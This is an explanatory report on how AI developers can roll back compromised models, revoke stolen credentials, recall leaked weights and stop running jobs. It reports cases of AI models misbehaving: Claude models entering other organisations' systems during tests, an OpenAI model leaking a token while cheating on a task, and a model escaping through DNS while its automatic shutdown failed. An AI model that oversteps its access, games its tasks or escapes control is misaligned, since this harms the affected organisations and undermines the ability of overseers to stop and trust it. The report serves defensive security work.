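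Unless the developer knows exactly what the intruder changed, it should first return to a known-good version. It can then train a new model from that version, leaving out all data the intruder could have edited, even if no monitor has flagged it.

### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback affects only what the model does next. It does not recover data that the bad version has already sent to an intruder or cancel a payment it has made. The developer has to look for such actions separately, and that search can take much more work than the rollback.

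Anthropic's search for unauthorised actions by its own models gives an idea of how large such a search can be, although it did not involve a rollback. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January 2026, was in a set of transcripts that the scan missed, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

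Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as serious as the first four. A developer can run a search like this only if it has kept the transcripts, and many of a hosted model's actions happen on customers' systems, where only the customers have the logs. If the developer uses a model to review the transcripts, it should use one that the intruder could not have altered.

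Stored memories can also carry a problem from the bad version to the good one. Many assistants and agents save notes about earlier work and read them at the start of a new task. If an altered agent saves the note "Finance has approved payments to this new account without a second check," the good version reads it after the rollback and may act on it.

OpenAI saw a mild version of this problem in 2025, when it found that users' stored memories sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse. Its account of the rollback does not mention removing any memories. A developer can prepare by recording which model version wrote each memory and when. It can then set aside everything a compromised version wrote until someone has reviewed it. Deleting all memories is quicker but also destroys users' legitimate ones.

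### Old backups and revoked credentials

Responders who roll back a model often also restore its servers' accounts, settings and permissions from a backup, which can undo earlier security work. Suppose a company backs up its login server on Monday, revokes a stolen key on Tuesday, and restores Monday's backup on Thursday. The restored server has no record of the revocation, so it accepts the stolen key again.

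The danger comes from restoring the system that determines which credentials are valid. Restoring a program that holds a copy of an old key is less serious, because the issuer still rejects the key and the program fails until someone gives it a new one. A backup made after the break-in began may also restore accounts that the intruder created.

A company can prevent this by keeping its record of revocations on a separate system that the restore does not touch. It should bring the old server back without a network connection, reapply every revocation made since the backup, and test some of the revoked credentials to confirm that the server refuses them. It should reconnect the server only after completing these steps.

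Rolling back an AI agent may also restore its old identity and permissions. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, propose treating every restored agent as a new one, even if its files are identical to the old agent's. It gets a new identity number and needs a new decision about what it may do. In their design, a separate ledger that a rollback can't reverse records revoked permissions and spent budgets.

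Suppose an agent is allowed to spend $100 and has spent $70 when the company restores a copy of it from before the spending. If the budget record is part of the copy, the agent can spend another $100, for a total of $170. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, it can spend at most the remaining $30.

The system also retires the running agent and activates the restored one in a single step, so a crash can't leave both able to act. Otherwise, two copies of an agent with permission to make payments could each spend the same budget. By contrast, a developer can let two versions of a chat model run side by side during a gradual rollback.

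The system made the expected decision in all 64 replays of 32 prepared cases. It also passed 16 tests in which the researchers interrupted it partway through a change. These were controlled cases, and the protection covers only actions that pass through the permission-checking service. If an agent can reach a bank or a cloud account by another route, restoring it under a new identity won't stop it from using that route.

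## Recalling model weights that have left the developer

A developer can shut down a bad version of a model on its own servers, but it can't stop anyone else who has the weights from running it. They can do so without contacting the developer, so the developer receives no request it could refuse.

The same applies to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI reversed its April 2025 update to GPT-4o but could not have reversed the release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that nobody can roll back every copy of a published model.

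A recall of leaked model weights has to reach each copy separately. Suppose 1,000 people download a leaked model and 99% of them delete it when asked. Ten copies remain, and any of the ten people who kept one can share it with a thousand more. By contrast, the issuer of a stolen API key can eventually disable every copy with a single revocation.

### When encryption can disable a copy

The exception is when an intruder copies encrypted weights without the decryption key. The developer can then make the copy permanently useless by destroying the key. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which proposes an encrypted file format for models, assumes that the attacker has the whole file and can use any tool on it. Without the key, recovering the weights or running the model should still be computationally infeasible. But the paper also assumes that the service holding the keys is secure, and an intruder with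 stolen credentials would probably attack that service next.

After a break-in, a developer can rely on encryption only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The thief copied only encrypted files. A developer may also have backups, partly trained versions and copies at partner companies, and one unencrypted copy is enough for the thief.
2. The thief did not get the key. The key service's log can help to establish this, if the intruder could not edit it.
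3. The thief can't get the key later. A developer that merely withholds the key leaves the thief free to keep the file and wait for another break-in. It is safer to encrypt the developer's own copy with a new key and then destroy the old key, including any backups of it.
4. The thief did not copy the weights from a machine that was running the model.

The encryption also has to come before the theft. OpenAI encrypted its research model in July 2026, which could protect the file from later intruders but could not affect any copy made earlier.

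The fourth condition is difficult because a machine normally has to decrypt a model to run it. Confidential computing addresses this by running the model in a part of the machine that the owner and other programs can't read. A developer can combine it with a key service as follows:

1. The machine starts, and its hardware measures the software that it has loaded.
2. The hardware signs the measurement in a way that the key service can trace to the manufacturer.
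3. The key service compares the measurement with a list of approved software.
4. If they match, the service sends the key to the protected part of the machine, which decrypts the weights.

NVIDIA's Blackwell graphics processors (GPUs) use a similar check. They release the keys for a protected session only after the check succeeds, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

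A thief who moves the encrypted file to an ordinary computer can't get the key, because that computer can't produce a signature that the key service could trace to the manufacturer. The developer can also remove a machine from the approved list, so that it can't get the key the next time it starts. Until then, it could presumably keep running the model already in its memory. The list needs protection too, because an intruder who got a malicious program approved could receive the key.

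Researchers disagree about whether NVIDIA's chips encrypt a running model's weights in GPU memory. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that they don't, even in confidential mode, because encryption would slow every access too much. The hardware instead blocks unauthorised programs from reading the memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that the Blackwell generation does encrypt it, but its researchers had no access to those chips in confidential mode. If *CloakLM* is right, a flaw in the access control could expose the weights.

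Physical access is another weakness. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, finds that hardware makers have given up some resistance to physical attacks to keep confidential computing fast. The developer therefore still has to trust the people who guard the data centre. The encrypted link to the GPU slows an 8-billion-parameter model by less than 7% and a 70-billion-parameter model by almost nothing.

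Encryption can protect a model on a customer's device without letting the developer revoke access to it. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes a design in which an attacker can easily copy the encrypted model but can't read the decryption key, which the device derives inside a protected area. Because the device can derive the key itself, the developer presumably can't withhold it later. Revoking access would require the device to get permission from the developer's server each time it loaded the model.

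Confidential computing for weights does not yet seem routine. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks introducing it fourth in importance.

### Leaks and withdrawn releases

In the best-known cases, the weights were not encrypted, and copies stayed in circulation whatever the developer did.

| Model | How it got out | What the developer did | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA | Leak, early March 2023 | Sent takedown notices; GitHub acted against 403 repositories | File-sharing downloads |
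| Mistral's "Miqu" | Leak, January 2024 | Confirmed the leak without demanding removal | The upload and other copies |
| Microsoft's WizardLM-2 | Deliberate release, April 2024 | Deleted it within hours | Re-uploads and commercially hosted versions |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Deliberate release, October 2022 | Runway, which had published it, deleted its Hugging Face page in August 2024 | Copies on Hugging Face and users' computers |

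According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Meta began offering LLaMA on February 24, 2023, only to researchers who requested access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, a user of the forum 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the model. BitTorrent lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to each other, so there was no central server from which Meta could have the file deleted. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) describes a proposal to add the link to Meta's own GitHub page for LLaMA, supposedly to save bandwidth. CyberScoop reported that several BitTorrent links were soon available.

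In a notice dated March 20, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove a project called llama-dl. GitHub applied the notice to the project and all its copies, a total of 403 repositories. That figure covers only one website and doesn't measure how many people already had the weights. In June, US senators still referred to the model's "unrestrained availability" in a letter to Meta's chief executive (Hawley, 2023).

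An anonymous user posted a compressed model on Hugging Face, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model. Mensch suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral, but did not demand the model's removal.

These two leaks show that weights released only to approved users can still leak. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, recommends considering such controlled downloads as an alternative to full release. LLaMA was a controlled download, and it leaked in a week. Another of the framework's options is to let vetted users try the model on controlled servers first, which keeps withdrawal possible for longer. The framework reports that the GLM-5.3 model went through such a stage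 before its weights became public.

Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 much faster than Meta responded to the LLaMA leak. Its researchers said they had "accidentally missed" a required safety test, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. But 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. A few hours is enough time to download a model of this size on a fast connection. At one gigabit per second, 280 GB, roughly the size of the larger WizardLM-2 model, takes less than 40 minutes.

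Some of the copies were commercial. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reports that the hosting company launched the model at almost the same time as Microsoft withdrew it, then kept it available as an "experimental" model. DeepInfra, another host, still offered the smaller version on its *microsoft/WizardLM-2-7B* page about two years later. Neither company seems to have treated Microsoft's deletion as an instruction to stop offering the models.

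Withdrawal can also leave users with less trustworthy copies. Later that April, ethanc8 (2024) listed alternative downloads in *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models*, but had not checked whether they matched the originals and warned readers of this. A malicious uploader could exploit such a lack of checking. A developer that withdraws a model can reduce this risk by leaving the hashes of the original files online, though the hashes also help people find a working copy.

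Downloaded copies of a model work equally well whether it was leaked or was published and later withdrawn, so the difference is mainly legal. People who download a leaked model usually have no permission to use it, while those who download a published one often have a licence to keep and share it. That licence does not end when the developer deletes the web page.

### Copies in other forms

People who receive a model often change it before passing it on. They may fine-tune it, merge it with another model or compress it to run on a laptop. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that one release can become a family of systems that its creator knows nothing about. A search for exact copies of the original file would miss these modified versions.

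The largest recent count covers models whose safety training someone had deliberately removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models published from January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 3,471 modified models and 8,164 compressed versions, or about 2.4 for each modified model. The ratio was much higher for popular producers. For example, other people had made roughly 1,800 compressed versions of 192 models by huihui-ai.

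These figures show how many copies may exist before anyone attempts a recall. They don't measure how many people re-upload a model after its removal. The true number of copies could differ considerably, because 10a Labs used an AI model to classify the pages without checking a sample by hand, and its count left out private copies and Chinese hosting sites.

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) traced models on Hugging Face to the models they came from and identified 33,870 source models. Of those, 1,612 (4.8%) had disappeared while models based on them were still listed, which shows that deleting a source model does not remove its derivatives. The 4.8% is not a failure rate for recalls, because owners delete models for many reasons and may not object to the derivatives.

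A recall may also have to follow several generations of modified models. More than 5% of the language models in the atlas were at least five steps from their original, but *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models modified two or more times accounted for only 7% of downloads.

### What each measure can reach

Reducing downloads is much easier than denying the model to someone determined to have it. Suppose 100,000 people would download a leaked model from Hugging Face, and ten of them intend serious harm. After Hugging Face removes it, 95% of the people who were merely curious give up. The ten have more reason to keep looking, and eight of them find a copy elsewhere. Downloads have fallen by about 95%, but the number of dangerous users has fallen by only 20%. (The numbers are invented.)

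Removing a model from hubs, the websites where people share models, mainly deters people who are just curious. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that motivated people can still get a model that someone has saved or posted elsewhere. Hubs can still make convenient copies much scarcer, because a few accounts supply many of them. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed models that 10a Labs counted.

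One of the three, Triangle104, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models. 10a Labs says copies of Triangle104's 936 compressed models persist elsewhere but doesn't count them. Removing models only from Hugging Face would also miss many users. Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found using modified models, 43% mentioned Ollama, a separate program and library for running models, while 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face.

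A developer can use legal notices against any website that has a known operator and obeys the relevant law. Under US copyright law, a hosting site generally removes material after a valid complaint, and the uploader can object. In *Legal issue(s)* (pierric), a Hugging Face employee passes on a complaint from the company Slingshot AI and tells the uploader how to dispute it. If the uploader objects on GitHub, the site restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner sues, according to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*. A developer unwilling to sue may therefore get the material removed only briefly. It is also disputed whether copyright protects model weights at all, since software sets the numbers during training.

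Licence terms reach even fewer people. According to ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*, an outside analysis, Meta's licence requires users who break its terms to delete every copy. A company with lawyers would probably comply, and a public project might too. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta Inc* reports that the makers of Heretic, a tool for removing safety training, deleted their Llama-based models after receiving a notice. Licence terms are unlikely to make a thief delete a copy, because the thief never agreed to them and is already breaking the law.

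A developer may be able to recognise its model from a suspicious service's answers. It can compare the service's replies to chosen questions with its own model's, or look for a watermark, a hidden pattern built into the model or its output. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat current methods with some effort. Even a perfect match only tells the developer whom to pursue, and if someone uses the model privately, the developer has no answers to test.

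Hosting companies have more power over very large models because few people own the hardware to run them. If each parameter takes one byte, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 GB of memory, or at least 13 GPUs with 80 GB each. Most people would have to rent these, and the rental company could refuse. A compressed 7-billion-parameter model needs only about 4 GB and fits on a laptop.

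A hosting company can refuse to run a model only if it knows what its customer is running. Even an openly hosted model may not appear under its original name; OctoAI listed WizardLM-2 as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". A customer who rents a bare machine can load an encrypted file that the hosting company can't inspect. Well-funded thieves may already own enough GPUs to run the model themselves. Action by hosting companies is probably the best of these measures against people of modest means who have a stolen frontier model, but it can't stop a government with its own data centres.

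None of these measures affects a thief who keeps the weights secret. The developer has no download page to take down, and it may not know that anyone has a copy.

### Companies that depend on a model

Even a company that wants to stop using a model may take a long time to do so. On November 20, 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). It concerned dependence on models that Chinese developers had published deliberately, so it did not involve a leak or a recall.

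*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarised the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report as warning that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The report's foreword applies "years" and "billions" more generally, to foreign technology that has become deeply embedded. Its main example is Huawei and ZTE's telecoms equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. For models adapted from Chinese originals, the foreword says that replacement "can take months of work" and that tracing them is far harder than locating equipment.

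Both estimates could be right. It seems plausible that a company that knows where it uses the model could replace it within months. It would have to choose a substitute, repeat any fine-tuning and test the result. Replacing the models across a whole economy could take years, because many companies may not know that a product they bought contains one. The chairs want the government to support American alternatives, which gives them a reason to emphasise the difficulty, and they do not report having timed an actual replacement.

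Replacing a model could involve a lot of work. Airbnb, for example, uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The article also says that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a contract with any Chinese developer or had paid one. A developer that wanted to warn such users about a fault might therefore have no customer list, whereas DigiCert knew whom to email when it had to revoke certificates.

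The developer also can't force these companies to install a repaired version. A company can prepare by recording which models it runs, which original model each one came from and which products use them. If it has also tested a substitute, it could then replace a faulty model without waiting for the developer.

### Whether leaked weights become less dangerous

Leaked weights lose some of their value as better models appear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, and Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months. By these estimates, someone who steals a leading model today may be able to download an open-weight model about as good for free within a year.

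This argument concerns marginal risk, the harm that a leaked model adds to what people could already do with other tools. Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds little risk if it only offers abilities that are already cheap and easy to obtain. Similarly, a stolen model is worth less to a rival company once customers can get a better one elsewhere.

A model keeps any dangerous abilities it has, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, after better models appear. Whoever has the old copy may even make it more capable by fine-tuning it or giving it new tools.

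The developer of a hosted proprietary model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. A thief who has the weights avoids these controls and can remove the model's safety training. For many criminals, a stronger hosted model is therefore a poor substitute for the stolen copy, which keeps its special value until an equally capable open-weight model appears.

Openly available models may soon match a stolen model's abilities. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's report in September 2026 that a new open-weight model from Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. Someone who stole Mythos Preview at that time would have gained roughly a five-month lead in building such tools. After that, the stolen copy would have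 added less risk, but only because many more people had the same ability.

The total danger falls only if defences improve. Tse and colleagues include this in their risk threshold, so whether a model is acceptable depends on how much harm society can absorb at the time. For cyberattacks, a five-month delay could let defenders use the stronger model to find and fix many weaknesses first. Progress against biological threats is likely to be slower, since new vaccines and better disease surveillance can take years. A measure that only delays access to leaked weights can therefore be worthwhile, especially where defenders can use the extra time.

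## Testing and preparing revocation in advance

Developers can check whether a stolen key still works by trying to use it, although they have no similar way to confirm that a thief has deleted a stolen model. They can practise revoking and testing keys before any break-in, and they can choose credentials that limit the damage if revocation comes late.

### Using the old key

The test call should be harmless even if the key works. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI agents handle keys, used two suitable calls. One looks up which GitHub user a credential belongs to, and the other lists OpenAI's models. Without a key, the OpenAI call returned error code 401, which means the service did not accept the caller's credentials.

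A refused request is weak evidence that a key has been revoked unless the same request would have succeeded with a valid key. Kenney and colleagues included a request that should succeed alongside those that should fail, because otherwise a machine with no internet connection would have passed their test. A responder can do the same by sending each request twice, first with the old key and then with its replacement.

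The type of error also matters. In one of the study's tests, a request failed with code 400 because the software had put the key in the wrong part of the request. A responder who counted every error as a refusal would have recorded that key as revoked. A timeout doesn't prove revocation either, nor does a message that the key lacks permission for that call.

At a large service, one refusal isn't enough. A minute after Leon deleted a Google key in one trial, 5% of requests still succeeded. At that rate, a responder would need 59 refusals in a row to have a 95% chance of catching a key that still worked (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). A reasonable schedule would be:

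1. Make one call with the old key just before revoking it, to confirm that the test works.
2. After the order to revoke, send a call every few seconds from at least three regions, until every region has refused the key for 30 minutes.
3. Test again after a day, after a week, and whenever someone restores the login system from a backup.

The responder should record the time, the region, the exact error and the result of the matching call with the new key. The record should identify the old key only by its last few characters, so that it doesn't contain another copy of the secret. The people who watch the logs also need to know about the test, or they may mistake it for the thief's activity.

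Some credentials have no harmless test call. The responder then has to find a substitute:

| Credential | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Password to an internal database | Log in from a machine inside the network without running any query |
| Key that can only add data | Send a deliberately incomplete record; a working key usually produces a complaint about the record, and a revoked one an error about the key |
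| Key for signing software | Sign a harmless file and check that ordinary computers reject it |
| Key to a service that the responder can't call | Ask the issuer when it revoked the key and when it last accepted it |

If none of these is possible, the responder should record the result as "unknown". This could happen often, since GitGuardian says almost half of the critical credentials it finds can't be tested automatically.

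The absence of logged activity is much weaker evidence that a key has been revoked than a refused request. Suppose a thief holds a working key and has a 2% chance of using it on any given day. The log would show no use for a week 87% of the time, and for 30 days 55% of the time. LiteLLM's intruder waited 136 days. Refused attempts in the log are more informative, because they show that someone has the key and that at least one server rejects it.

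The test covers only the credential that the responder presents. To check whether sessions survive revocation, someone has to open a session with the key, revoke the key, and then keep using the session. Even if an agent's token is refused, some of its work may still be running.

### Limiting the damage from late revocation

In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Vladyslav Parakhin, an engineer at the login company Okta, simulated four ways to limit what an agent can do after someone revokes its credential. In the main scenario, a sales agent performs 100 operations per time step, an abstract unit that could stand for a second or a hundredth of a second.

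| Design | Setting in the simulation | Operations after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The credential lasts 60 steps | 6,000 |
| Checking on use | The system checks the credential every 23 steps | 2,400 |
| Immediate notice | The notice takes 5 steps to arrive | 500 |
| Budget | The credential allows 50 operations | 50 |

These results come from simulations and follow directly from the settings. An expiry of five steps would have allowed 500 operations, the same as immediate notice. Parakhin also revoked the credential at the start of its life, which is the worst case for expiry. The comparison slightly favors checking on use because it assumes a network delay of one step for that method and five for immediate notice. With a delay of five steps for both, checking on use would allow 2,800 operations.

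The four designs rank differently in the other two scenarios. With slower payment agents, all four allowed an average of 15 to 35 operations, and immediate notice allowed the fewest. In the third scenario, agents suddenly began to misbehave and the system revoked their access automatically. Checking every ten steps allowed about 11 operations, a budget of 100 allowed 16, and immediate notice allowed 108. A budget is the only one of the four designs whose limit does not rise with the agent's speed, but these results show that it is not always the best choice.

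The limit applies separately to each capability, or permission, so an agent with 20 permissions and a budget of 50 operations for each could still perform 1,000 operations. Parakhin also points out that a budget limits the number of operations, not the harm they do, so an intruder could choose the 50 most damaging ones. A developer can set much smaller budgets for destructive actions, such as one deletion per approval.

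A budget works best together with an expiry time. A thief who uses 10 of 50 operations could otherwise save the remaining 40 for months. With both limits in place,

uses after revocation ≤ the smaller of *n* and *v* × *T*,

where *n* is the budget, *v* the agent's speed and *T* the credential's lifetime. If an agent performs one operation a minute and has a budget of 50, a five-minute lifetime cuts the maximum from 50 to 5.

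In the simulation's pseudocode, the agent's own record holds the count of remaining operations, but a compromised agent would have no reason to stop at zero. The service has to keep the count instead, which is harder when several gateways accept the same credential. If ten gateways each allowed 50 operations, a thief could perform 500. The gateways need either a shared count or a fixed share of the limit, such as five operations each.

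### What frequent checks cost

Agents with smaller budgets have to renew more often. According to Parakhin, an agent has to contact the issuer for 2% of its operations with a budget of 50, and for 10% with a budget of 10.

Short expiry times have a similar drawback. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes tokens that last about five minutes. The agent has to renew them, and renewal fails if someone has revoked the agent's access. This works if tasks finish quickly, but every renewal adds a delay. *AIP* (2026), an identity protocol for agents, relies on tokens that last less than an hour and leaves a full revocation system to its second version. At 100 operations a second, an agent could perform 30,000 operations in five minutes and 360,000 in an hour.

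Frequent checks can shorten the delay before a revocation takes effect without slowing the agent much. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a prototype that stands between agents and the cloud systems they control. It checked a revocation service for updates every five seconds. After a revocation, the prototype took an average of 2.6 seconds to start refusing all requests, and the longest delay was 5.2 seconds. An agent performing 100 operations a second could complete 520 in that time.

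The prototype's full set of checks added 28 milliseconds to each action on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, and 137 milliseconds on Amazon's cloud. Checking whether the target system had changed and creating a temporary credential took most of that time, so checking for revocation seems to have added little delay.

It is harder to decide what a system should do when the checking service itself fails. When the researchers cut the prototype off from its revocation service, it refused every request as soon as its saved information expired. This behavior, called failing closed, keeps attackers out, but an outage then stops every legitimate agent too, and an attacker could cause one deliberately. A system that fails open keeps running, but an attacker can keep using a revoked credential by blocking the checks, as is possible under browsers' soft-fail policy.

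A developer can set different rules for different actions. For example, it could let agents read data for a few minutes without a check but immediately refuse payments, deletions and new credentials. Budgets also help, because an agent that loses contact with the issuer can use only what remains of its budget.

### Changing keys without an outage

For routine key changes, a developer can avoid an outage by keeping both the old and new keys valid until a date set at the start. It watches the logs to see which programs still use the old key, then disables that key on the set date. If the service allows keys to be disabled without being deleted, the developer can wait a few days before deleting the old one, so that it can quickly restore a forgotten program by re-enabling the key.

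This overlap is unsafe during a live intrusion, when the team should block the intruder and revoke the old key before creating a new one. After a theft, an overlap may be acceptable if something else blocks the thief. Apple provided such a block in April 2026 by refusing to approve new software under OpenAI's old certificate. Some services let the owner of an API key restrict its use to certain network addresses, so a developer could limit the old key to its own servers during the overlap, provided that the intruder isn't on one of them.

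### Keeping keys away from agents

A vault makes keys easier to replace because the agent never holds them. The agent names the service it needs, and a trusted program outside the agent's control adds the key to the request. To change a key, the developer updates it once in the vault instead of in every agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes a related arrangement for older services, in which a gateway checks the agent's token and exchanges it for the API key the service expects.

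A vault that kept agents from reading tokens might have prevented a leak at OpenAI. One of the company's internal models publicly posted a researcher's GitHub token while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

Kenney and colleagues tested a vault made by their own company, Corvic. In one experiment, a program successfully called GitHub without holding the key. They looked for keys in the program's settings and in 12 common file locations but found none. They also sent requests to three outside services that return whatever they receive, and no key came back. All 16 of their security checks passed. However, they chose this small set of checks themselves and did not measure how quickly the vault can replace a key.

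The vault does much less against an intruder who controls the agent, because the agent can still send requests through it. Kenney and colleagues used their own judgment to score the risk of various threats from 1 to 25. They estimated that the vault lowered the score for secrets pasted into prompts from 25 to 4, but lowered the score for connections with too many permissions only from 20 to 15.

A responder therefore has to block the compromised agent's connection to the vault before replacing the key. Otherwise, the vault would add the new key to the intruder's next request, and the intruder would not notice any difference.

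A vault also puts many keys in one place. In 2024, Hugging Face disclosed that someone had accessed secrets stored for its Spaces, where users host AI applications, without authorisation, and it advised affected users to replace them. If an intruder breaks into a vault, the developer might have to replace everything in it at once, so it needs a way to do that without the vault's normal administrator accounts.

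### Rehearsing a break-in

A rehearsal shows whether people can carry out a revocation, which testing the software alone can't show. Kenney and colleagues recommend recording each connection's owner, permissions, expiry date and replacement method, then practising revocation and emergency replacement.

Suppose a developer rehearses the theft of everything that its build pipeline can read. (The example is invented.) It could proceed as follows:

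1. The organiser hides 20 decoy credentials among the real ones and opens a few sessions with real credentials.
2. The organiser tells the on-call staff that an intruder has controlled the pipeline for ten days.
3. The staff list every credential that the intruder could have reached and find someone who can revoke each one.
4. They revoke the credentials, while a test program keeps trying the old ones and records the last time each worked.
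5. The organiser checks the sessions opened in the first step.

The first few rehearsals should probably use a copy of the real systems. Later ones need to include live services, because a copy may leave out the forgotten programs that are most likely to break.

The developer can then report four measures:

| Measure | Invented result | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the inventory revoked | 171 of 180 (95%) | Three credentials still work, and nobody could test the other six |
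| Time to last accepted use | Median 4 minutes, longest 3 hours | The longest time matters most, because an intruder needs only one working credential |
| Services broken | 7, including 2 that customers use | These services need a faster way to receive new keys |
| Items nobody owned | 11 | A real response would stall while staff looked for someone with permission to act |

Time to last accepted use can be calculated only for the credentials the service eventually refused. The three that still work have no final time yet, so leaving them out without saying so would make the response look faster than it was.

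The decoys help estimate how many credentials are missing from the inventory. If the staff found 18 of the 20 decoys, their list probably covers about 90% of the credentials. A list of 180 real credentials would then suggest a true total of around 200. On that estimate, the staff revoked about 86% of the credentials the intruder could have reached (171 ÷ 200), rather than 95% (171 ÷ 180).

Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because staff with an 86% chance of finding each decoy would still find all 20 about 5% of the time. The estimate also assumes that the decoys are as hard to find as the real credentials. Old accounts that everyone believes to be unused, like those Cloudflare missed, are probably harder to find.

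A developer that rehearses only on weekday mornings, with its best engineers present, will learn little about how it would respond on a Sunday night. DigiCert lost hours in 2024 partly because only one team could get the data the company needed, so a developer should sometimes rehearse without a key member of staff.

### What AI developers have disclosed

According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company's central system of the same name halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 gives the same figure in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), its report on *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, 2026.

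The Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how OpenAI can stop a training job. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a serious problem, they can stop the job by sending its ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the servers find that it no longer has permission and refuse. Saved copies of those permissions can delay this by up to 35 seconds, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

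Control Room fails closed, so if it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests that depend on it until it works again. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. Customers' services use a separate system, so the 35-second figure does not apply to a rollback of ChatGPT.

An incident at OpenAI shows why a stop system needs testing. On September 20, 2026, a research model that was supposed to be offline got a message out through DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot reports that an alert followed within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. US lawmakers were pushing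 for AI "kill switches" at the time, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026).

If staff had ordered a stop when they acknowledged the alert, and the new system had worked as OpenAI describes, the model would have run for less than 19 minutes after getting out instead of almost three hours. Nearly all of those minutes would have been spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do, so cutting the 35 seconds to zero would make little difference in a case like this.

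The 35 seconds also covers only the model's output. OpenAI would have to deal separately with any jobs the model had started on other companies' servers and any keys it had copied, and the halt time is no guide to how long that would take.

Outside checks may eventually provide better evidence. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. An embedded assessor could independently measure how quickly a stop order takes effect, but checking whether OpenAI can revoke stolen credentials would be a separate task.

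OpenAI's figure doesn't show whether the company is ahead of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, because a fair comparison would need the same measurement from each. The automatic revocation of leaked Anthropic keys and Leon's tests of Google keys concern customers' credentials, so they don't show how quickly either company could stop one of its own models or replace the keys in its own build pipeline. Each developer would also need to report the number of trials, the slowest result, and whether timing started at the alert or at the order to stop.
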